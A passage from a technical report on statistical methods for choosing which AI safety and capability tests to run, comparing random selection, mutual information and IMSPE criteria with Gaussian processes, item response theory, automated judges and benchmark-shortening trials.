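Random tests also let the team check the surrogate's accuracy. If the team picks a few tests at random from its list and compares the results with predictions it made beforehand, the average squared error is a fair estimate of the surrogate's error over the whole list (plus the noise), whatever is wrong with the surrogate. Tests chosen by MI or IMSPE don't provide such an estimate, because the choice of tests depends on the surrogate.

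### When to let a criterion take over

The main objection to spreading tests out is that the design doesn't adapt to what the team learns. If the first results show that the wording of the instructions hardly matters, a space-filling design still varies the wording. It also tests budgets that users rarely choose as much as those they use every day.

Leatherman and colleagues go further and advise against both of the space-filling designs they tested whenever prediction is the goal, because their IMSPE designs usually predicted better even with a guessed lengthscale. This is compatible with Gramacy's warning because they fixed every design in advance, so a bad estimate of the lengthscale could make their predictions worse but couldn't affect where they tested. In Gramacy's example, each bad estimate led to badly placed tests, which then produced another bad estimate. This feedback loop is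 a larger danger than the initial guess, so a team could reasonably use IMSPE with a guessed lengthscale for its first tests, provided it doesn't rely on a lengthscale re-estimated from only two or three results.

Waiting too long to re-estimate the correlations is also a mistake. Christen and Sansó, in *Advances in the Design of Gaussian Processes as Surrogate Models*, use a quick approximation to the one-step IMSPE rule that tends to spread tests across the input space when there are few of them and to favour uncertain regions later. When they chose large batches without updating the correlations, the tests gathered in the regions that had looked most uncertain at the start, and they found the designs unsatisfactory.

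*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers. It found that labeling typical images worked best when the budget was small, and labeling unusual ones worked best when it was large. Its method for small budgets groups similar images and labels a typical one from each group. A typical example is informative about many others, while an unusual one is mainly useful once the common cases are settled. For the 300 hacking tests, this means starting with the families, as predictive MI did.

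There is no agreed point at which to switch. An often-cited rule for computer experiments is to use ten runs per input, which would be 40 for an AI evaluation with four inputs, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has had mixed reviews. In the experiments described so far, the starting set ranged from about an eighth of all runs in Zhang and colleagues' study to two-fifths in Zhu and Hainy's plume problem. For a team with 20 tests, that would be three to eight. The higher end is probably safer, because three tests make only three pairs, and the team can run all eight at the same time.

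It is better to base the decision on which test the criterion selects under each of several hyperparameter settings that fit the team's results. In the first table of this section, IMSPE selects x = 5 with all three lengthscales, so the team doesn't need to know which lengthscale is right before running that test. If the selected test changes with the settings, the team can run a test for which the settings predict clearly different results, or add another spread-out test and check again.

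The team should also predict each result before seeing it and divide the squared error by the variance the surrogate gave for that result, including noise. If the surrogate is right, these ratios should average about 1, and the average of eight would fall between roughly 0.3 and 2.2 in 95% of cases. With eight results, the check can therefore detect only large mistakes, such as a lengthscale of 4 when the truth is ½, which would give an expected ratio of about 6 at x = 5. If the average is well above 2, the team should go back to spreading its tests out, even if it has already started choosing them by a criterion.

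## What changes when a test can only be passed or failed

Both criteria have so far been applied mainly to numerical scores with Gaussian noise. Many safety tests record only whether an AI system failed, for example by leaking a password, and others record counts or severity grades. Some of the variance formulas behind both criteria don't hold for these results, and a test for a rare failure can have very different values under the two criteria.

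### One more trial of a rare failure

Let p be the chance that a system fails a particular test on any one trial. A team can describe its uncertainty about p with a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a mean of α/(α + β). Each failure adds 1 to α and each pass adds 1 to β. Beta(1, 1) gives equal weight to every failure rate from 0 to 1, while Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%. The expected fall in the variance of p from one more trial is

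αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1)²)

The table compares this with the information the trial gives about p. It also shows the expected fall in the variance of the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/(αβ).

| Belief about the failure rate | Fall in variance of p | Fall in variance of log odds | Information about p (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), mean 50% | 0.0278 | 1.0000 | 0.193 |
| Beta(20, 20), mean 50% | 0.000149 | 0.0025 | 0.0123 |
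| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 0.00000097 | 0.0101 | 0.0042 |

The first test scores about 28,600 times higher than the third on variance reduction on the probability scale, but only about 46 times higher on information. A team that minimises squared error in p will therefore almost ignore the rare failure. That is reasonable if the failure is a badly formatted answer. But if it is a leak of dangerous instructions, a rate of 2% instead of 0.1% means 20,000 leaks per million requests instead of 1,000, which could decide whether a company can release the system.

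Log odds give more weight to such differences. On that scale the first test's advantage over the third shrinks to 99 to 1, and the second and third tests swap places. The information column is the same on both scales. The earlier defence of squared error, that the team should pick the scale on which errors matter equally, still applies. The choice of scale often mattered little with numerical scores, but with rare failures it can change the value of a test by a factor of several hundred.

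A single failure can also leave the team less certain about p. Under Beta(1, 99), a failure raises the variance of p from 0.000098 to 0.00019, because higher failure rates have become more plausible. This cannot happen with a GP whose hyperparameters are fixed. (On the log-odds scale, the same failure lowers the variance from 1.66 to 0.66, so even the direction of the change depends on the scale.)

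The team now has a reason to wait for each result before choosing the next test. After a failure, another trial of the same test would lower the variance of p by 1.9 times as much as the first trial was expected to, compared with 3% less than expected from the first trial after a pass. If the team fixes its list of tests in advance, it cannot move trials towards the tests that have produced failures. The benefit of waiting may be small when failures are rare on every test, since the first trial ends in a pass 99 times out of 100 and the plan hardly changes.

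### A hidden score behind each pass or failure

Separate Beta distributions ignore what one test reveals about another. GP classification keeps the correlations between tests by giving each test a hidden score f(x), which follows a GP, and converting it into a chance of passing:

P(pass at x) = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and this version is called the probit model. A hidden score of 0 gives a 50% chance of passing, and a score of 2 gives 98%. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is a common alternative to Φ.

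Before any tests, the hidden scores are jointly normal. After a pass, the surrogate multiplies the probability of each possible score f by Φ(f). This makes low scores much less probable but barely changes the probability of high ones, so the distribution becomes skewed and the usual update formulas no longer hold. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) uses the skewed distribution directly, but most software replaces it with a normal one. The Laplace approximation centres the normal distribution on the most probable scores and sets its variance from the curvature there. Expectation propagation adjusts the approximation one result at a time to bring it close to the true distribution.

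*Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) points out that both methods in effect treat each pass or failure as a Gaussian measurement with its own noise variance. With the Laplace method and a logistic curve, this variance is 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance of a pass at the most probable hidden score. It is 4 when q is 50% and about 101 when q is 99%. The earlier formula for posterior variance therefore still holds approximately, but its noise variances now depend on the results.

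The one-step IMSPE rule survives better than one might expect. For any target quantity t and any pass-or-fail result y, the expected fall in the variance of t is exactly

Cov(t, y)² / (q(1 − q))

where q is now the surrogate's overall predicted chance of a pass. Like the earlier gain formula, this is a squared covariance divided by the variance of the result. It is exact because y has only two possible values, so the updated mean of t has only two as well, and a straight line fits two points perfectly. The covariance itself still has to come from the approximate posterior.

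This formula averages over the two possible results, a pass and a failure. A planner who wants to look two runs ahead needs the updated surrogate for each result. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) notes that those updates have no exact formula, but gives one for the chance that a pass rate lies below a set limit.

The target t can be the hidden score or the pass rate, and the choice matters as much as it did for log odds. Letham and colleagues describe the conversion from hidden scores to pass rates as squashing the variance. For example, suppose the hidden scores of two tests both have a variance of 1, but one has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 3. Under IMSPE over hidden scores, they are equally uncertain. The variance of the pass rate, however, is 0.083 for the first test and 0.0024 for the second, about 35 times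 less.

MI is the same for hidden scores and pass rates. Houlsby and colleagues calculate it with their BALD formula. If the hidden score has mean μ and variance v, the information in bits is approximately

h(Φ(μ/√(v + 1))) − C exp(−μ²/(2(v + C²))) / √(v + C²)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The two tests above score 0.28 and 0.04 bits.

MI depends on what the team wants to learn about. The ratio of 46 to 1 in the Beta example was for information about the failure rate. If the target is instead the result of a single future trial, as in EPIG, one trial gives 0.057 nats under Beta(1, 1) and 0.000038 nats under Beta(1, 99), a ratio of nearly 1,500 to 1. A team that worries about rare failures should make the failure rate its target, because one future trial will almost certainly be a pass whatever the rate.

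### Repeating a test until its pass rate looks Gaussian

A team could avoid GP classification by running each test N times and treating the observed pass rate as a Gaussian measurement with noise variance p(1 − p)/N. All the earlier formulas would then apply. The approximation works well when failure rates are moderate and N is large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which, with 100 trials, the usual Gaussian 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That error would be serious in a published result but would rarely change which test a team runs next.

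The approximation fails when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. If a system passes all 20 trials, the estimated noise variance is zero, so the surrogate's failure rate is fixed at exactly zero and both criteria assign no value to repeating the test. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, there would still be a 5% chance after 20 passes that the failure rate is above 13%.

Bowyer and colleagues also show when a Gaussian interval includes impossible rates. If the observed failure rate is 1%, the 95% interval extends below zero when there are fewer than 380 trials. At $168 per run, the price of a solve by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, 380 runs would cost about $64,000 for one test.

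Some researchers model the passes and failures directly instead. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) run each chosen test of a robot's control program three times, so the observed success rate can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Their neural network surrogate predicts the chance of success, and they choose tests with the BALD formula. Even their numerical scores were not Gaussian, because robots tended either to fail completely or to achieve something, so they modelled each score with a mixture of two normal distributions.

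### One hidden trait

Item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to compare people who have answered different questions, makes a stronger assumption than GP classification. It explains all of a system's results by a few hidden traits, often only one. In the two-parameter model that Spagliardi and colleagues fitted to safety benchmarks, the chance of a safe response to a test item is

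P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with θ. The item's Fisher information measures how precisely its result would determine θ near the current estimate:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when P is 50%, so the most useful item is one whose difficulty matches the system's trait (θ = b). At that point, an item with a discrimination of 1 has an information of 0.25, and an item with a discrimination of 2 has an information of 1. If both items are 3 units too difficult, their information falls to 0.045 and 0.010, so the more discriminating item is the worse choice. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to language models by repeatedly running the most informative item and re-estimating θ.

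When the posterior for θ is narrow, with a small variance s², both criteria reduce to this rule. The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P), so the covariance between θ and the result is about aP(1 − P)s². Putting this into the exact formula for the fall in variance gives

fall in variance ≈ (aP(1 − P)s²)² / (P(1 − P)) = s⁴I

For MI, uncertainty about θ gives the pass rate a variance of about (aP(1 − P))²s². The entropy of a pass-or-fail result is a curved function of the pass rate, with second derivative −1/(P(1 − P)) in nats. Its average over the plausible pass rates is therefore lower than the entropy at the average rate, and the difference is the information:

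MI ≈ ½ (aP(1 − P))²s² / (P(1 − P)) = ½ s²I

Since s² is the same for every candidate, both criteria select the item with the largest I. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the size of I depends on the units of θ, but changing the units multiplies every item's information by the same number, so the same item is selected. The two criteria also agree if the team averages squared errors over predicted pass rates instead of θ, because near the current estimate every pass rate moves in proportion to θ.

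The two criteria disagree again if the posterior is wide, as it would be after the first few tests. Suppose θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On a very hard test, systems with θ above 2 always pass and all others always fail. On a noisy test of medium difficulty, the chance of a pass is Φ(0.58θ). The expected fall in the variance of θ is larger for the noisy test (0.16 compared with 0.13), so IMSPE would select it. The hard test gives more information (0.157 bits compared with 0.125), so MI would select that one.

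Even when the criteria select the same test, it may not suit a safety team. A test that the system fails 1% of the time provides 1/25 as much Fisher information as an equally discriminating test that it fails half the time. The first test would need to be five times as discriminating to make up the difference. A team that chooses tests by Fisher information will therefore tend to skip those the system almost always passes, although these may reveal the most harmful failures.

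The selected items are also unrepresentative. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of tests for an AI agent, warns that the pass rate on items chosen this way may differ greatly from the pass rate on the whole benchmark. If every item's difficulty matches the system's trait, a weak system and a strong one will both pass about half of their items. The team therefore has to report the estimate of θ, or use that estimate to predict results on the skipped items.

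All of this requires good estimates of a and b, which come from earlier results on other systems. If those estimates are noisy, the rule will tend to pick items whose discrimination has been overestimated by chance. *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2026) simulated tests calibrated on 250 to 1,000 people and found that allowing for uncertainty in the item parameters made the trait estimates more accurate, especially for people at the extremes. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 to 82 models per benchmark, so the problem is probably worse for AI systems. A team with newly written tests has no earlier results on them, so it would have to rely on a surrogate that uses the content of the tests.

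### Several traits and graded results

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait. A system might refuse direct requests for help with a crime but follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. With several traits, a becomes a list of discriminations, one for each trait, and an item's information becomes the matrix P(1 − P)aaᵀ. If Σ is the current covariance matrix of the traits, the matrix after the next item is approximately

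Σ₁ = (Σ⁻¹ + P(1 − P)aaᵀ)⁻¹

The two criteria can now disagree even when the posterior is narrow. D-optimality, which Fink and colleagues use, minimises the determinant of Σ₁ and so maximises approximate MI with the traits. A-optimality minimises the trace of Σ₁. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* uses both rules to select items for tests of several traits.

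For example, suppose two unrelated traits have variances of 1 and 0.2. One item measures only the first trait, with a discrimination of 1, and another measures only the second, with a discrimination of 3. The system has a 50% chance of passing each item. The first item would lower the total variance by 0.20 and the second by 0.06, so A-optimality selects the first. The second would give more information, 0.19 nats compared with 0.11, so D-optimality selects it.

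Both rules look only one item ahead. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) argue that such rules tend to use up the most discriminating items too early, when the traits are still poorly known. They trained a neural network on simulated tests to take later choices into account when choosing each item. On a set of cognitive tests for people, the network reached the required precision with fewer items than MI did. The simulations need calibrated items, so this method too is better suited to an established benchmark than to a new one.

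Spagliardi and colleagues reduced graded judgments to safe or unsafe, and acknowledge that this discards information about severity. If half of one system's responses are mildly harmful and half of another's are extremely harmful, both have a failure rate of 50%. A surrogate can instead predict the probability of each grade, which is all MI needs, so no further assumptions are required. To use squared error on the grades themselves, the team has to give each grade a number, and so decide whether moving from grade 1 to grade 2 matters as much as moving from 4 to 5. IRT avoids this by measuring squared error on the hidden traits. *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* uses the determinant and trace rules with graded responses in this way. Counts also need their own model, because the noise in a count usually grows with its average.

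### Errors by an automated judge

In many safety tests, another language model decides whether a response counts as a failure. Let the judge's sensitivity be the chance that it flags a real failure, and its specificity the chance that it clears a real pass. With J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use for judged accuracy gives

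flag rate = J × p + (1 − specificity)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the true failure rate is 1%, it flags about 5.9% of responses, and about 85% of those flags are wrong. To correct this bias, we can subtract the false positive rate (5%) from the flag rate and divide by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.85 here). Dividing by J also multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/J², or about 1.4.

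Even if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, each verdict gives less information than a true result. With this judge, the Fisher information about p is 72% of its full value when p is 50%, but 13% when p is 1%. A team studying a failure that rare would need nearly eight times as many trials as with a perfect judge. A surrogate can account for this by predicting the flag rate instead of the failure rate, and both criteria will then give judged tests lower scores.

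Unknown judge errors are harder to handle. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge can be much less reliable for one model than for another. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's calibration to correct both can reverse the comparison between them. In one case, the corrected estimate of the difference was negative with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

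Safety judges can also be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, and found that average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the judges would probably do better on the full set of responses, most of which are clear refusals. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

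If the surrogate treats verdicts as true results, both criteria will favour the tests with the most uncertain verdicts, and repeating those tests will only measure the judge's mistakes more precisely. To avoid this, the team can include human checks among its candidate experiments. Lee and colleagues start with about ten human-labelled examples each of correct and incorrect responses, then collect more of whichever kind would most narrow the final interval. If the judge accepts 30% of responses as correct, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, their method still needs about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited judged responses. With only 20 expensive runs, a team would do better to have people check every result.

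## Trials of both criteria on AI systems

Mutual information and IMSPE can save a team money only if the result of one test helps to predict the results of others, as it often does for language models. *Are We Testing Too Much* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. It cites studies of three widely used benchmarks in which fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. This is probably because many questions draw on the same skills. If hacking tests overlap as much, a team could run 60 of them and learn most of what 300 would show.

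The surrogate also needs a measure of how closely tests are related. Token budgets lie on a scale, so the distance between two of them is obvious, but there is no natural distance between guessing a password and forging a certificate. Researchers have tried comparing tests by their written descriptions and by earlier models' results on them.

### Relating tests by their descriptions

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) compared the maximum-variance rule (ALM) with the one-step IMSPE rule (ALC) on language models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and checked 8,529 mathematics problems covering 78 capabilities, such as polynomial factorisation and Bayesian inference. Each capability had roughly 109 problems, and a model's score was the share it solved. A text encoder turned each capability's name and description into 512 numbers, and t-SNE, a method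 for plotting high-dimensional data, reduced these to two coordinates. A GP then predicted scores from the coordinates.

The main subject was another OpenAI model, o3-mini. Half of the capabilities were candidates and the other half were the test set. Each series started with two random candidates, and one of the two rules chose the rest. Prediction error on the test set fell at about the same rate under both rules. ALC lowered the surrogate's uncertainty faster, but it is designed to do that. With fixed hyperparameters, it would have done so even if the scores had been random numbers. The results for other models were similar.

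Afkanpour and colleagues compared the two rules with each other but not with random selection, so their trial can't show that either rule is worth using. On an artificial problem, a fading wave with 32 candidate points, ALC reduced the error faster than ALM over 200 repetitions.

The result on mathematics may be weaker partly because similar descriptions did not always mean similar scores. Within algebra, o3-mini solved 97% of the problems in abstract algebra but only 50% of those on exponential and logarithmic equations. The standard error of each score is below 5 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. A surrogate that predicts similar scores for neighbours on the map will make errors like this under any rule for choosing tests. t-SNE also keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve the longer distances that a GP needs to estimate its lengthscale.

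Anwar and colleagues had the same difficulty with robots. Their surrogate compared tasks by their written instructions, and at first it gave too much weight to nouns, treating two different actions on the same object as more alike than the same action on two objects. So they gave the verbs four times the weight of the full instruction. This helped, but predictions were still worse than with task descriptions fitted to the complete results, which a team would not have in advance.

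Their selection rule was BALD, applied to one pair of control program and task at a time. It measures how much a trial would reveal about that pair's own results, so it is closer to the maximum-variance rule, corrected for noise, than to predictive MI. They also took into account that someone has to rearrange the scene whenever the task changes:

score = I / (λc + 1)

I is the expected information, c is the penalty for switching from the current task to the new one, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. If λ is 1 and c is 3, a new task is chosen only if its expected information is more than four times that of the task already set up.

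In AI evaluation, a run usually costs more than switching, so a team might divide the information by the run's expected price. At the prices given earlier for GPT-6 Astra, an attempt at the Zero Energy range would then have to offer about 250 times as much information as an ordinary benchmark task to be chosen. Whether the rule selected the range would depend mostly on the correlation assumed in the surrogate between results on cheap tasks and results on the range. If that correlation is set too high, the team will spend its whole budget on cheap tasks and learn little about the range.

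To deal with the cold start, Anwar and colleagues first tried every control program three times on one random task, and afterwards chose one experiment in ten at random. They estimated uncertainty by making ten predictions from the same neural network, randomly switching off different parts of it each time. They acknowledge that this technique has not been rigorously tested. When they used the more common approach of training several networks, the networks overfitted the small early datasets.

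They then replayed stored results from four sets of robot experiments, two of which had 500 or more program-task pairs, and allowed 1,500 trials in each. Choosing trials by information gain was only marginally better than choosing at random for predicting the full distribution of results, and the advantage varied between datasets. It was clearly better for estimating average results, and often took less experimental effort.

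This reverses the expected pattern, in which information gain improves probability forecasts and IMSPE improves averages. Anwar and colleagues suggest that full distributions are hard to learn while data are sparse. Their rule also ignored what a trial would reveal about other pairs, which probably contributed. One dataset had a single trial per pair, so they had to assume how much the results would vary, which makes its probability scores weak evidence either way.

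On the two datasets from physical robots, choosing a task and trying every program on it generally took less effort than choosing a program and task together. A team testing several AI systems could likewise run all of them on a cyber range that takes a long time to set up.

### Relating tests by earlier models' results

If the same earlier models passed two questions and the same ones failed them, a new model will probably do equally well on both, even if the questions look nothing alike. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, build this into a kernel. For two questions a and b,

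k(a, b) = α exp(−(β/K) Σ (sₐ − s_b)²)

The sum runs over K earlier models, sₐ and s_b are a model's scores on the two questions, and α and β are hyperparameters. If each score is a pass or a fail, the sum is the number of earlier models that passed one question and failed the other. The surrogate's initial prediction for each question is the earlier models' average score on it.

The method selects the question that gives the most information about the new model's average score on the whole benchmark. The surrogate models this average as a single Gaussian variable. As shown earlier, MI and IMSPE always lead to the same choice for such a target, so this is a trial of both criteria.

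The method needs earlier results detailed enough to tell the questions apart. On each question, nine earlier models can produce at most 512 different patterns of passes and failures, so many questions in a large benchmark will share a pattern. When too many do, the method chooses at random instead, because Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that choosing by information can then do harm. With pass-or-fail scores and half of the available earlier models, the method chose at random on three of six benchmarks, and on a fourth when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones.

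Where the patterns were mostly distinct, choosing questions by information gave more accurate estimates than choosing them at random with the same surrogate, and both did better than averaging scores on random questions. The advantage grew with the number of earlier models. Replacing each pass or failure with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer also helped a lot, but Spagliardi and colleagues note that these probabilities are often unavailable for models whose weights are private.

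Cordero Encinar and colleagues treated passes and failures as numbers with Gaussian noise. A more correct model of these outcomes gave worse estimates and took much longer to compute. A team that only wants an average over hundreds of questions may therefore not need the more elaborate surrogates of the previous section. This doesn't apply to a rare failure on one test, because the errors of the Gaussian approximation can't average out there.

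*Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more ways of choosing questions. Its surrogate was a neural network that took the questions' text and earlier models' results as input. The table shows how many percentage points the estimated benchmark score was from the true one. A dash means the calculation was too slow to run.

| Benchmark | Questions asked | Random | Most uncertain result | Most information | Learned policy |
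|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 100 of 805 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 of 13,021 | 3.8 | 5.5 | – | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 of 28,659 | 2.2 | 6.3 | – | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 100 of 14,042 | 1.8 | 5.0 | – | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 of 80 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Li and colleagues found that choosing the question with the most uncertain result did worse than random choice on four of the five benchmarks, and that choosing the most informative question did worse on both benchmarks where they could try it. They report that both rules failed to explore the full range of questions. They blame the surrogate, which could not separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty that more results would remove. The second rule also measured information about the network's hidden summary of the model, not about the results they wanted to predict. Bickford Smith and colleagues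 criticised this version of MI, so the result is little evidence about predictive MI.

The learned policy was a second neural network, trained on models whose results were all known. After each choice, it received a reward equal to the fall in average squared error on the questions not yet asked. It therefore had the same aim as IMSPE, but it learned from actual errors, while IMSPE relies on the surrogate's estimate of them. The policy's success suggests that reducing squared error is a reasonable aim and that the surrogate's variances are the weak point. Some of its advantage may come from planning several choices ahead, which neither one-step rule does.

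The policy has to be trained on earlier results. Li and colleagues used results from 1,000 models for the Open LLM Leaderboard but from only 23 for HELM-Lite. Even on HELM-Lite, the policy had an error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for random choice, each with a standard deviation of about half a point between repetitions.

On MMLU, Li and colleagues found that the plain average of 100 random questions missed the full score by 4.2 points. Using the surrogate to fill in the missing results cut this error to 1.8 points, and choosing the questions with the learned policy cut it further to 1.3. The surrogate thus accounted for more than 80% of the improvement, and the choice of questions for the rest. The proportions were nearly the same on HELM-Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard. But on Chatbot Arena, where they had results for only six models, the surrogate raised the error of random choice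 from 3.6 to 5.2 points.

### Six safety benchmarks

Of these trials, only the one by Spagliardi and colleagues is about safety. For each benchmark, they repeatedly set aside ten models and fitted an IRT model to the results of the others. They then tested the ten with Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive method mentioned earlier. This method selects questions by Fisher information, as MI and IMSPE both do once a model's trait is fairly well known.

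They measured how well the shortened test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. The table compares adaptive and random choice at the point where adaptive choice first reached 0.90. Adaptive choice never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the figures there are for the largest number of questions tried. The last column gives the largest number of questions they tried before random choice caught up.

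| Benchmark (questions) | Questions asked | Adaptive | Random | Adaptive ahead until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 260 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 68 |
| SimpleSafety (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 63 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 234 |

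On AIR-Bench, six well-chosen questions out of 5,694 nearly reproduced the full ranking. With 38 questions, though, adaptive choice reached 0.94 and random choice 0.93, and by about 50 there was little left to gain. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark having only a few questions that sharply separate safer models from less safe ones. The adaptive method soon uses these up, while larger random samples include more of them by chance.

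Ordinary sampling error could explain the figures just as well. Suppose the models' safety scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and every question is equally good. Scores on six random questions would then be expected to correlate at about 0.73 with the full scores, and scores on 38 at about 0.94, close to what Spagliardi and colleagues observed. Random choice may have caught up with adaptive choice because a few dozen questions are enough to rank models that differ this much. If so, adaptive choice is most useful when a team can ask very few questions or has to compare systems that are nearly equally safe.

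On HarmBench, choosing questions at random worked as well as choosing them adaptively almost from the start. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark was easy to shorten because the models differed little. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the sampling argument, since models that differ less should be harder to rank with a few questions.

SafetyBench is the most worrying case for a team that trusts its surrogate. Adaptive choice was well ahead with about 20 questions, but random choice reached 0.90 with roughly 556, while adaptive choice had not reached it with 3,000. The IRT model reached 0.97 when the questions were random, so the fault must lie in the selection. Only 19 models were left for calibrating 11,435 questions, so the method may often have picked questions whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, the risk noted earlier. But the biology benchmark had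 equally few models, and adaptive choice did better there.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried to predict when adaptive choice would help from how much a benchmark's questions varied in discrimination, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In theory, adaptive choice can help more when a few questions discriminate much better than the rest. The measure was only a rough guide. SimpleSafety had the least variation (0.46) but benefited clearly from adaptive choice, and HarmBench had more (0.61) but did not benefit.

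A ranking of ten models also does not measure how often a system fails or how badly, which is what a safety team most needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The safest of the ten may not be safe enough. On Anthropic Red Team, the IRT model could still rank the 67 of 77 models that had safety scores above 95%.

If a new system fails a question that every earlier model passed, a team that relies on earlier results to shorten its tests will probably miss the failure. Spagliardi and colleagues left such questions out of their fixed subsets because they don't help to rank models. The kernel in *BayesAME* doesn't distinguish between them, since their patterns of earlier results are identical.

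All six benchmarks consist of single questions, which are cheap to run. Spagliardi and colleagues hope to test agents next, and Ling and colleagues list a method that already applies Fisher information to coding agents. Savings would be worth more for agents because each run costs more, but there are fewer earlier results to learn from.

### How good random choice already is

*Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) examines why random subsets often reproduce benchmark results well but are unstable from one draw to the next. For k tests drawn from N, the standard error of the average is

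√( (V/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1) )

where V is the variance of the results across all N tests. If a system would pass half of 300 hacking tests, the pass rate on 20 random ones has a standard error of 10.8 points, so about one draw in twenty would be off by more than 21 points. A team that makes only one draw has no way of knowing whether it was unlucky. It could reduce the risk by drawing two tests from each of the ten families. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Li and colleagues spread their random questions evenly over its six datasets, and the plain average was then off by 2.3 points instead of 4.3. On HELM-Lite and MMLU, spreading them out made much less difference.

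Ling and colleagues conclude that random sampling can remain competitive with more complex methods, and recommend broader random sampling when a team can't meet a method's requirements. They find no single percentage of tests that is safe to drop from every benchmark.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson et al., 2026) compared ways of combining agents' scores on different tasks into a ranking while scores were still coming in. In each round, an algorithm picked a task and two agents, received a score for each agent, and updated its ranking. One experiment simulated scores for eight agents on 57 Atari games from published averages and standard deviations. It measured the average error of the ranking over 10,000 rounds, counting both mistakes about which agents were the top three and mistakes in their order.

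Averaging the scores had worked very well on artificial data but had the highest error on the Atari games, at 0.242. The best method, which considered only which agent did better in each comparison, had an error of 0.019. A method that favoured games on which the agents scored badly had an error of 0.241. A safety team might favour difficult tests in the same way, which can distort an overall ranking that is meant to be fair.

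Most of the algorithms picked games at random, and Lanctot and colleagues leave choosing by uncertainty to future work, so their study is not evidence for or against either criterion. It does show that combining results poorly can produce large errors even when the choice of tests is reasonable.

Ling and colleagues list AutoJudger, a method for testing models that handle both images and text. An AI agent uses its judgement to pick each question, and an IRT model estimates the tested model's ability. The agent can consider what the questions mean, which a kernel built only from earlier scores can't. But a team can't calculate in advance how much it should expect to learn from the agent's choices.

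### Predicting a new model from older ones

Almost all of these trials used existing results or simulated new ones from them. When a rule selected a test, the researchers looked up its result, so they could repeat a series hundreds of times and compare the estimate with the full benchmark. This makes the comparisons more precise but leaves out practical difficulties such as crashed runs, exceeded budgets and waiting for results. The candidates were also tests that someone had already thought worth running on many models, whereas a safety team often has to write new ones.

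The choice of "new" models also makes the results optimistic. In most trials, the researchers picked these models at random, so a test model was often closely related to earlier ones. A real evaluation concerns the latest system, which may have abilities that no earlier model had.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) measures the difference this makes. It compares several rules, including mutual information and explained variance, for choosing five benchmarks from which to predict a model's results on the others. Explained variance has the same aim as IMSPE. The study used older models to choose the benchmarks and fit the predictions, then tested the predictions on newer models. As a control, it also split the same models at random.

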